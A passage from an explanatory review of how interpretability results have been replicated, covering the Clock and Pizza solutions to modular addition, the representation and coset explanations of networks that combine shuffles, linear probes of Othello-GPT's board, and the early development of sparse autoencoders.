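Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As they increased the share of ordinary attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. The team still obtained a Pizza after several tries with a width of 1,024 and fully ordinary attention. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular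 embeddings, compared with 12 percent or less of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left most of these solutions unexplained.

Someone retraining such a network therefore needs a much more exact description than "a small transformer that adds modulo a prime", including its width and the form of its attention. In networks without attention, even adding the two input vectors instead of placing them side by side changed the outcome. Accuracy can't be used to tell a Clock from a Pizza, since both can answer every question correctly. Finding a Pizza does not refute the account by Nanda and colleagues, which Zhong and colleagues confirmed for a network with ordinary attention. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a study of harder modular tasks, assumes an algorithm based on trigonometric identities because its transformer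 has attention. This is a reasonable starting point, but the wide Pizza network shows that attention alone does not guarantee a Clock.

Researchers later ran into the same lack of a unique solution in the circuits of language models.

### Two explanations of how a network combines shuffles

The main change Zhong and colleagues had made was to the network. In a dispute that began the same year, two teams trained the same kind of network but disagreed about what it was doing.

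Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied whether networks trained on related tasks learn related algorithms. They moved from addition to groups in general. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the ways of shuffling a row of cards. Their main network took two shuffles of five cards and had to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, but three cards, which have only six, are enough to explain both sides of the dispute.

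Chughtai and colleagues based their explanation on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. To get one for three cards, put the cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every shuffle now leaves the triangle alone, rotates it or reflects it, and a 2 × 2 matrix describes each of these movements. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network does this:

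1. It looks up the matrices of the two input shuffles.
2. It multiplies them.
3. For each candidate answer, it multiplies the result by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries, a sum called the trace. For three cards, the right answer scores 2. A wrong answer scores 0 if it is off by a reflection and −1 if it is off by a rotation.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, and the procedure becomes the one Nanda and colleagues had found. The proposal was attractive because one algorithm would cover every group.

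In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued that the network does not multiply matrices. Their explanation starts with a subgroup, a smaller set of shuffles that is itself a group, such as the two shuffles that leave the card in place 1 where it is. A subgroup divides all the shuffles into sets of equal size, called cosets. This one gives three cosets of two shuffles each, grouped by whether they send the card in place 1 to place 1, 2 or 3.

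Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two shuffles together move a card from place 1 to place 3. The first shuffle takes the card to some place, and the second has to take it from there to place 3. The neuron adds two numbers:

- 2, 0 or −2, if the first shuffle sends the card in place 1 to place 1, 2 or 3
- −2, 0 or 2, if the second shuffle fills place 3 with the card from place 1, 2 or 3

The sum is zero exactly when the two places match, so a nonzero sum rules out a move from 1 to 3. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative sums, but a second neuron with the signs reversed outputs a positive value for them. With enough such neurons, the network can rule out every shuffle but one.

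### Why the same evidence fitted both

Chughtai and colleagues had a good deal of evidence. Two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in their main network's output scores, and its embeddings consisted almost entirely of the same two. They could recover the matrices of the combined shuffle from the hidden layer with almost no error. Removing the more important of these matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

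Stander and colleagues reproduced some of this evidence, failed to reproduce the rest, and added tests of their own. This is how they saw the two explanations:

| Observation | Representations predict it? | Cosets predict it? | Did Stander and colleagues find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores correlate with traces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embeddings work as a table of matrices | Yes | No | Only for the one-dimensional case |
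| The hidden layer multiplies matrices | Yes | No | Only for the one-dimensional case |
| Neuron inputs are nearly constant on cosets | No | Yes | Yes, for the great majority of neurons |
| Loss falls if absolute values replace ReLU | No | Yes | Yes |

The one-dimensional case is the "sign" of a shuffle, which is 1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The last row follows from how the coset neurons work. With absolute values, a neuron responds to both negative and positive sums, so it no longer loses half of its information.

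The three-card example shows how the networks could look so much as if they were using representations. The numbers 2, 0 and −2 are constant on cosets, but they are also the horizontal positions of the triangle's corners when one side lies flat. The matrices move these corners around, so the numbers are also a combination of matrix entries. Anyone who searches such a neuron for representations will find one. Stander and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, and showed that counting shared cosets would also make the output scores correlate with traces.

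The ablation does not distinguish between the two explanations either. Whether the combined shuffle moves a card from place 1 to place 3 can be written, apart from a constant, as another combination of entries in its matrix. Removing the matrix from the hidden layer therefore also removes the information about cosets, so both explanations predict that the network will fail. Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence that this information mattered, but the evidence did not show how the network computed it.

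Stander and colleagues based their challenge on a reimplementation with new seeds, and they had access to advice from two of the three original authors. They copied the published set-up but wrote their own training code, and trained 128 new networks on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. They do not mention using the code or networks that Chughtai and colleagues had released. They thank Chughtai for discussions throughout the project, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. This contact makes it less likely that they simply misunderstood the original method, though they still describe working out why the two analyses diverged as a major effort. A new seed can produce a different solution, so looking for cosets in the original network would have removed one more doubt.

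### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained another 100 networks on shuffles of five objects. All the networks they examined had both properties, with neuron inputs that were combinations of the entries of one representation and also constant on cosets. This makes it unlikely that the earlier teams had simply trained different kinds of network.

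Wu and colleagues argued that both explanations were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had explained when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but many choices of weights would satisfy that condition, including some that would make a poor network. Both teams had missed that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For three cards, these vectors point to the corners of the triangle, and for five, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron input gives the positions of such vectors along a line, just as 2, 0 and −2 give the horizontal positions of the corners. An input has this form if and only if it has both of the properties that the earlier teams had noticed.

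Under the new explanation, a complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. This explains why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The common one needs five vectors and 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy:

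1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out by how much the right answer beats its closest rival in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count a question as proved if the lead is larger than the possible difference.

If the explanation is right, the idealised network favours the correct answer by the same margin on every pair of shuffles, so checking one pair is enough. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for measuring accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs. A vague or wrong explanation should give a slower proof or a weaker guarantee.

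The new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks. For about half of them it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues found that many of these failed networks departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. They claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained, which is a modest result for such a small task. Ordinary measurements would probably not have revealed the problem, because the networks that failed the test still had both properties that earlier researchers had reported.

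A proof based on the coset explanation alone could guarantee only 0 percent accuracy for every network. This doesn't show that the explanation is false, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and they accept that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. This does more damage to the original argument, because a successful intervention provides much weaker support for an explanation if a network that works differently would also pass. A failed intervention can still count strongly against an explanation.

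### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to reconcile the Clock and the Pizza. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. Of the numbers from 0 to 14, five leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and three leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, but only 14 does both. A set of numbers with the same remainder is called a coset. A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be divided up this way, so McCracken and colleagues proposed approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Each neuron narrows the answer to a neighbourhood on its own circle, and the neighbourhoods on different circles overlap at the right answer.

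They trained networks with and without attention, with one to four layers, and used the exact transformer designs of Zhong and colleagues. Their theory predicts that a logarithmic number of circles is enough, so the number should rise slowly as the modulus grows. The counts for Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention fitted a logarithmic curve very closely. This is good evidence for a shared pattern because the theory could easily have failed the test.

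McCracken and colleagues accept that the Clock and the Pizza still compute their features very differently, and compare them to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. Whether a replicator has found "the same algorithm" therefore depends on the level of detail in the original claim. For example, finding a Pizza replicates the claim that networks use approximate cosets, but not the claim that they add angles.

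Researchers still disagree about how the dispute over shuffles ended. McCracken and colleagues write that Stander and colleagues refuted the claim that networks universally use the representation algorithm. Wu and colleagues regard the two explanations as partial descriptions of the same structure. Wu and colleagues' reading is better supported, because every network they examined had both properties and the combined explanation gave guarantees that neither earlier explanation could.

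A more recent example concerns multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier researchers had reported that this task requires waves of every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to the choice of Fourier transform. The standard transform suits addition because it orders the numbers by repeatedly adding 1. Multiplication needs a transform that orders them by repeated multiplication. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The product of 2 and 6 can be found by adding their positions in this list, 2 and 3, and taking the fifth number. That number is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. With a transform suited to this order, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding positions on a circle. Repeating the original measurement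 with the standard transform and new seeds would have produced the same crowded spectrum, even though that spectrum was a poor guide to the algorithm.

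## 2022 to 2026: Othello-GPT and its representation of the board

In 2022, researchers reported that a transformer trained on the board game Othello tracks the state of the board, but in a form that linear probes could not read. A few months later, Neel Nanda read nearly the whole board with linear probes by training them to predict whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Other researchers have since retrained the network from scratch, examined individual neurons and compared the probes with stricter baselines.

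### A network trained on lists of moves

Two Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times in a game, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes work.

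In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on such lists. It had eight layers, each with eight heads, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary had one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and its task was to predict the next move. Nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a grid or that discs flip. The team wanted to know whether such a network merely memorises which moves tend to follow which, or also represents the process that produces them.

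They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Most later researchers use the name Othello-GPT for the second version. Its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a network without any games that began with it. This network still chose an illegal move only 0.02 percent of the time on games it had not seen.

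### Sixty-four probes and a random network

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the activations at one layer whether the square was empty, black or white. They tried linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, and nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer of ReLU neurons in between. These were the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Network | Linear probes | Nonlinear probes |
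|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

For comparison, always answering "empty" is wrong about 47 percent of the time.

The probe's error rate of 1.7 percent has two possible explanations. The network may compute the board state, which the probe then reads from the activations. Or the activations may contain little more than the list of moves, and the probe may compute the board state itself. Nanda later pointed out that, in the extreme case, a powerful enough probe could recover the moves and replay the whole game. Linear probes are less open to this objection because they can compute so little.

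The network with random weights served as a control. Its activations still contain information about the moves, but the nonlinear probes barely outperformed the linear ones on it. A probe of this size therefore could not reconstruct the board from that information alone, so training must have added something the probe could use. The control does not show how much of the final step of reconstructing the board the probe was still doing.

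Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the information the probes found. They picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as a different colour. They repeated this at five successive layers, then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted an error for each legal move missing from the top ranks and each illegal move among them. Across 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, while the unedited network averaged 2.68 against the same altered boards. For 1,000 positions that can't occur in play, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

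This is strong evidence that the network uses something closely related to what the probes detected. Because the linear probes did badly, the team also concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way".

### Mine and theirs

Nanda doubted the second conclusion. A network that stored a whole board as something other than directions in activation space would be a serious counterexample to the usual view of features. He also distrusted the edits, because adjusting activations step by step is a powerful method that might push the network far from its normal operation. According to his post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023), experts disagreed beforehand about whether the representation was linear. Chris Olah had predicted that it was, with the probe doing some computation on top of it, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the original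 authors, thought it was nonlinear.

Nanda did not start with probes. He found the answer by studying a single neuron:

1. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one. This made a square that he labels C0 illegal when it had been legal.
2. He patched activations from the original run into the altered one, first by layer and then by neuron. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 was enough by itself to restore 75 percent of the effect on C0's score.
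3. He ran the network on 50 games and looked at the 30 positions where this neuron was most active. In some of them D1 was white and E2 black, and in others it was the other way round.
4. He relabelled the discs according to whose turn it was. Now the pattern was always the same, with the opponent's disc on D1 and a disc of the player about to move on E2.

C0, D1 and E2 lie next to each other on a diagonal. If C0 is empty, a player who moves there traps the disc on D1, so the neuron detects one way C0 can be a legal move. The network predicts moves for both players, so this depends on which discs are "mine" and which are "theirs" at each move, not on their colours.

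This explains why the linear probes failed. Write t = +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. For a given disc, write m = +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product of the two:

| Turn | Disc | t | m | c = t · m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
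| Black | Theirs | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Mine | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Theirs | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the network stores t and m as two directions but does not store c. A linear probe for colour can only compute a score of the form

a · t + b · m + k

and this score has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Add the scores of the two black rows, and a and b cancel, leaving 2k, so k must be positive. Add the scores of the two white rows, and the result is again 2k, so k must be negative. No choice of a, b and k can satisfy both conditions. However much data the probe gets, it will fail as long as the data include both players' turns.

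A linear probe can still recognise empty squares. Discs occupy about 47 percent of squares, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong about 23.5 percent of the time. Li and colleagues measured an error rate of 20.4 percent, and later teams obtained about 25 percent.

The problem disappears if the probe is given only black's turns, because colour and ownership are then the same. On white's turns they are exact opposites. Nanda trained a separate linear probe on each player's turns, and both were almost perfectly accurate. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's turns once he reversed its output. He left out the first and last five moves of every game, which made his task somewhat easier than the original.

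A nonlinear probe has no trouble with colour, because

c = |t + m| − 1

and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, as they do in the Pizza networks. Nanda suspected that the original probes had learned a combination of this kind. If so, they partly read the board and partly computed it. The network had done the hard part, which is to keep track of the flips, and the probe converted ownership into colour. This would also explain why the original edits worked. At any one move t is fixed, so turning a black disc white is the same as turning one of "my" discs into one of "theirs", which is a change the network can use.

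Nanda could now make such edits much more simply. He measured how far the residual stream after layer 4 pointed along the "mine" direction for a square, then flipped the sign of this number and multiplied it by a scale factor. In his first attempt, with a factor of 1, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Other cases needed a different factor, and in one the edit worked better at layer 3. He considered this the weakest part of his study because he had tried only a handful of examples.

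### What the reanalysis required

Nanda got his main results in about 20 hours over a long weekend. He used the weights, data and code that Li had released, and wrote that the project would have been impossible without them. He also had his own library, TransformerLens, and much experience with similar networks. But he had never trained a probe, and he knew nothing about Othello, so he began by playing against a computer for up to an hour. He guessed the probe's training settings and they worked on the first long run, so linear probing evidently needs little expertise in tuning.

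Nanda thanked Olah and three of the six original authors, Li, Wattenberg and David Bau, for their advice. By his account, the decisive clue came from the neuron, and Olah later supplied the tidier wording of "mine" and "theirs". The advice therefore seems to have mattered less than the files. The files may have mattered mainly because they saved time, since other outsiders later trained equivalent networks. But without them, Nanda could not have shown that the original network had a linear representation all along.

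The post also describes how Nanda reached the result, including the experiments that led nowhere and the clues he missed. Such accounts are rarely written down, and a newcomer might learn more from this one than from the final graphs. Early on, Nanda saw attention heads that attended only to every other move, but did not realise what this meant. He tried the linear probe before checking his hunch properly, partly because he was late for work.

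Nanda's systematic follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), again used the released weights. Wattenberg had co-written the original paper, while Lee, who was new to the project, ran all the experiments. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for linear probes of colour. To edit a square, the team added the relevant direction to the residual stream at every layer. Over 1,000 test cases, this left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the original, more elaborate method and 2.72 with no edit.

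The edits are much better evidence than the control, which tested the new probes on a network with random weights. The probes were at most 37 percent accurate there, while guessing the most common state of each square gave 61.8 percent. Because the probes did worse than guessing, the control shows little about what a fair probe could have extracted.

Wattenberg's involvement means the paper is not an independent check. But it also makes a misunderstanding of the original experiment by Nanda very unlikely, and Wattenberg had apparently expected the opposite result. The paper presents its findings as an addition to the 2022 work, not a contradiction of it. This is fair regarding the existence of the board representation, but the claim that the representation was essentially nonlinear turned out to be wrong.

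### Training the network again

All this evidence concerned one set of weights. Three later projects trained new networks, but they did not all test the same claims:

| | Legal moves | Linear probe for colour | Linear probe for mine/theirs | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazineh and colleagues | Up to 99.9% | 75.8% at best | 99.5% at best | Work in some layers |
| Yuan and Søgaard | Over 99.9% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
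| Wong | 99.97% | Not tested | Over 98% | Not tested |

The first and most complete repetition was *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023), which trained networks with one to eight layers on more than 20 million simulated games. Its probe results for the eight-layer network were almost the same as those Nanda and Lee obtained on the original weights. It is hard to judge how independently Hazineh and colleagues arrived at recoding the board as "mine" and "theirs". They credit Nanda's post with raising the possibility of a linear representation but say that it lacked an interpretable one, although the post does explain the recoding.

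Hazineh and colleagues also took two possible moves from the same position and edited the network's activations after the second move so that the probe's output matched the board after the first. Edits to the middle layers early in the game shifted the network's predictions towards those for the first move. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, even though the probes were most accurate there, most likely because the network has already used the board by then. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, and Nanda and colleagues had found that an edit often has to cover several layers to change the predictions.

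The one-layer network chose legal moves about 95 percent of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it, about as well as from the first layer of the large network (90.8 percent). Yet editing this representation made little difference to the network's moves, so the network represented much of the board but apparently did not use it. A network with four layers and a single head per layer did respond to edits, much as the large one did.

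*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) covered far more designs. The team trained seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the two original datasets. When trained on all the random games, every model's top choice was an illegal move less than 0.1 percent of the time. The team compared the models with each other rather than probing for the board, because they were wary of spurious correlations. They looked for a linear map that would turn one model's final-layer activations into another's, and measured how similar the results were. The scores ranged from about 69 to 97 percent, which the team regards as stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier studies provided.

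Similar activations are weak evidence that the models share a representation of the board, because two models that see the same list of moves could have similar activations just from encoding the moves. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games, and on the random games such models still chose an illegal move 24 to 38 percent of the time. Models that weak may not represent the board well. The study does show that the ability to predict legal moves is not limited to one architecture. It did not test whether a linear probe can read "mine" and "theirs" in the other six models, or whether those models use that information.

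Wong repeated the work in 2025 as a first project in interpretability. To save computing time, Wong shrank the board to 6 × 6 and trained a network of 6 million parameters on 2 million random games, using a general-purpose public training program. The linear probes worked, and Wong found a neuron in layer 5 much like Nanda's. It responds when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opponent's piece and F4 holds a piece of the player to move, which makes F2 a legal move. Wong left out the edits and referred readers to the ARENA course's tutorial on them.

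Of the three projects, this one gives the most evidence on whether written accounts are enough to replicate a result. Wong, a newcomer, got the main probing results on a new network from a paper and a blog post, apparently without help from their authors. But the conditions were favourable, since Nanda's post came with a notebook of working code and the tutorial covered the same experiments. Wong also knew from the start that the probes should predict ownership, the one thing the original team had missed.

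### A board on which nothing flips

The random-network control was not a very demanding baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg replaced it with a better one, which predicts the board from the moves alone by recording which player placed each disc but never flipping any. This method is right about every empty square and every disc that has changed colour an even number of times, and its accuracy was 80 percent.

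Given this baseline, a probe could match the best linear result from 2022 without any information about flips. Li and colleagues' best linear probe was 79.6 percent accurate, a small improvement on the random network's 73.3 percent. Garg's own linear probe for colour was 74 percent accurate, clearly below the baseline.

Garg expresses a probe's success as the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

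share = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The moves determine the board completely, so the highest possible accuracy is 1. The linear probe for colour therefore scores (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. For "mine" and "theirs", the baseline is 81 percent and a linear probe reaches 99 percent, which is 92 percent of the possible improvement. This is the best evidence so far that the linear probe reads something the network computed, since a linear probe can hardly compute the flips by itself. Only the edits show that the network also uses this information.

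Garg's nonlinear probe for colour achieved 45 percent of the possible improvement, or about 89 percent accuracy, whereas Li and colleagues reported 98.3 percent. The nonlinear result evidently depends on the probe's design and training. The linear result has been far more stable, with accuracy of 99 percent or more in three separate studies of full-sized networks.

### Many local rules

A person playing Othello applies one rule about trapping discs to every square and direction. Even if the network represents the board, it might instead have learned hundreds of narrow rules, each for a particular group of squares.

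In 2024 Jennifer Lin and three colleagues argued for this view in the forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lin's team found neurons that follow explicit rules. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responds if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". Nanda and colleagues had already seen a sign that the network takes shortcuts. From about midgame, its predictions of the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly.

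Singh and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2024 post, tried to find out how many neurons behave like this. They trained a decision tree for every neuron to predict its activation from a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The questions could cover who owned a square, which move came last and which discs had just flipped, but each prediction could use at most four of them. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

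They then tested whether the rules have the expected effect. For each square, they chose one pattern of discs that makes it a legal move and disabled the neurons whose rules matched that pattern. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in positions where the square was legal because of this pattern, and by 0.031 where it was legal for another reason. It fell below 1 percent of its original value in 5.8 percent of the first group and 1.5 percent of the second. The effect is specific to the pattern, but the network usually kept predicting the move, so it must have other ways of determining that the move is legal.

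Much of the evidence suggests that the network does have a real model of the board. Most of the rules in layers 5 and 6 are about the contents of squares, so a neuron can apply them only if it has access to the board. When Singh and colleagues built their trees from the network's own board representation instead of the true board, the trees worked about as well. The edits also support this view, because if the network relied mainly on rules about sequences of moves, changing the owner of one disc would not produce the right set of new legal moves so reliably. Even in the second half of the game, where Nanda and colleagues had found the shortcuts, edits left 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without them.

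Local rules explain only part of the mechanism. Singh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Maar that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without following such rules. More than half the neurons in layer 5 also did not fit a short decision tree, although some may follow rules too long for a tree of four questions. Local rules are compatible with a board representation, since the network seems to maintain one and many narrow rules help to update it and to read legal moves from it. But they are evidence against the idea that the network learned the general rule for trapping discs once and applies it everywhere.

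Two of the original authors have since returned to a related question, whether the board representation is itself just a collection of unrelated parts. A set of linear probes for 64 squares with three possible states consists of 192 separate directions. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (May 2026) trained a probe that has to build all of them from one vector per square and one per state. The score for state c on square s is

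r_s · B · f_c

where r_s stands for the square, f_c for the state, and B is a matrix that the probe computes from the activations. This probe was also about 99 percent accurate, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and edits based on it worked. It also yielded almost exactly the directions that ordinary linear probes had found separately.

The reduction in parameters is smaller than it looks. A probe that chooses between three states needs only two directions per square, so 65,536 parameters would be enough without any shared structure. The vectors for the squares do form a surface on which the board's rows and columns are visible, which suggests that the network represents the squares as parts of a grid. But Lee and colleagues did not test the local rules, and a network could have a well-organised representation of the board and still use hundreds of narrow rules to update it.

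### When the network breaks the rules

In November 2026, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reported that when the released network generated 1,000 whole games by itself, 115 of them contained an illegal move. This is compatible with the 0.01 percent error rate from the original test, which covered only the network's top-ranked move. Cao and colleagues instead chose each move at random according to the probabilities the network assigned. An illegal move in about one of every 475 draws is enough to affect 11.5 percent of games.

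Cao and colleagues considered three types of illegal move: moving to an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. They replaced one move in each game with an illegal one, gave the games to the network, and trained linear probes on its activations at that move. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 78 percent when the probes also classified the type of violation.

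The team then tried to detect violations without labelled examples. They measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next and compared this with the usual distance at that stage of a game. Given one legal and one illegal move, this method ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the features of the best sparse autoencoder, this rose to about 75 percent. These are correlations, and Cao and colleagues leave testing whether the network uses any of this information to future work.

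They also point out that the results depend heavily on the training games. According to their summary of a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, the version trained on championship games can accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games when a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. The version trained on random games does not have these problems. This fits the 2022 results, in which nonlinear probes made more than five times as many errors on the championship version as on the random one. Claims about "Othello-GPT" should therefore specify which version they concern.

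Finally, Cao and colleagues found a defect in the data they used, a public file of 990,623 random games. The file lists the games in alphabetical order and was cut off at 45 megabytes, so one of the four opening moves accounts for only 10.8 percent of the games instead of 25 percent. Their loading program also shuffled only a small part of the file at a time, so a new random seed still drew games from the same first one or two percent. They warn that "a different seed is not a replication." The defect probably matters little for the main findings, since Li and colleagues, Hazineh and colleagues and Wong all generated their own random games. But a replicator who downloads the same file will be missing the same games.

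## 2022 to 2023: Sparse autoencoders, found in parallel and rebuilt from a paper

Researchers could probe Othello-GPT for the board because they already knew what a board consists of. Nobody has a comparable list of the features in a language model, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to extract one from the model's activations. Between December 2022 and October 2023, three groups published work on SAEs while exchanging comments and advice. Neel Nanda then rebuilt the most detailed of their results on a different network.

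### More features than neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such mixtures make single neurons poor features. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2022, had shown that small networks can learn to do this if the features are rare in the training data.

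The reason rarity matters is easiest to see with two neurons and three features. Suppose the network spaces the three directions 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 2 is present, with strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). We can read the features back by measuring how far this activation points along each direction. The readings are −1, 2 and −1, and setting the negative ones to zero gives the correct strengths. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right features show up, but at half their strength. If all three are present with strength 1, they cancel and the activation is zero.

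Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. Many plausible features are rare enough for this. Arabic script, for example, made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens for Anthropic's small model.

Rarity also helps researchers find the directions. Robert Huben describes the task as a game in *Explaining “Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders”*. One player secretly picks three directions in three-dimensional space, then shows the other player many points that each combine at most two of them. The points lie on three planes, and each pair of planes meets along one of the secret directions, so the second player can work out the directions from the points alone.

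### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is a small network that first works out which features are present in an activation and then tries to rebuild the activation from them. Bricken and colleagues used this version:

f = ReLU(W_e · (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d · f + b_d

Here x is the activation, f lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The encoder matrix W_e detects features. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is the direction of one feature, with a length of 1, and together the columns form the dictionary. The biases b_e and b_d are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

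loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the m features, and the experimenter chooses its strength, λ.

Suppose the dictionary consists of the three directions above, with biases of zero and λ = 0.1. For the activation (−1, 1.73), the encoder gives f = (0, 2, 0) and the decoder returns 2 · d2, which is exactly the original. The error is zero and the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A dictionary with one direction per neuron could reconstruct the same activation as 1 × (−1, 0) plus 1.73 × (0, 1). This is also exact, but the penalty is 0.1 × (1 + 1.73) = 0.273. Training therefore tends to find directions that reconstruct an activation with few features.

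The penalty also tends to make SAEs of this kind underestimate how active their features are. If the SAE lowers feature 2 from 2 to 1.95, the error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.195, so the total loss is slightly smaller.

Two practical details caused trouble for replicators. One is that the decoder's directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, an SAE could double the length of d2, halve the feature's activity, and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty. The other is that features can die. A feature that is inactive on every input doesn't affect the output, so training can't improve it, and it wastes space in the dictionary. If λ is too high, nearly all features can die.

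### An interim report without code

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published this idea in December 2022 in a report from the AI safety company Conjecture, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. To find out whether such a simple method finds the true features or just directions that reconstruct the data well, they tested it on artificial activations made from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. For each true feature, they found the most similar direction in the SAE's dictionary. They then averaged these similarities into a score, where 1 means perfect recovery.

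With a suitable penalty, the SAE recovered almost all the features, which slightly surprised the researchers. Penalties across nearly a tenfold range worked, as did dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

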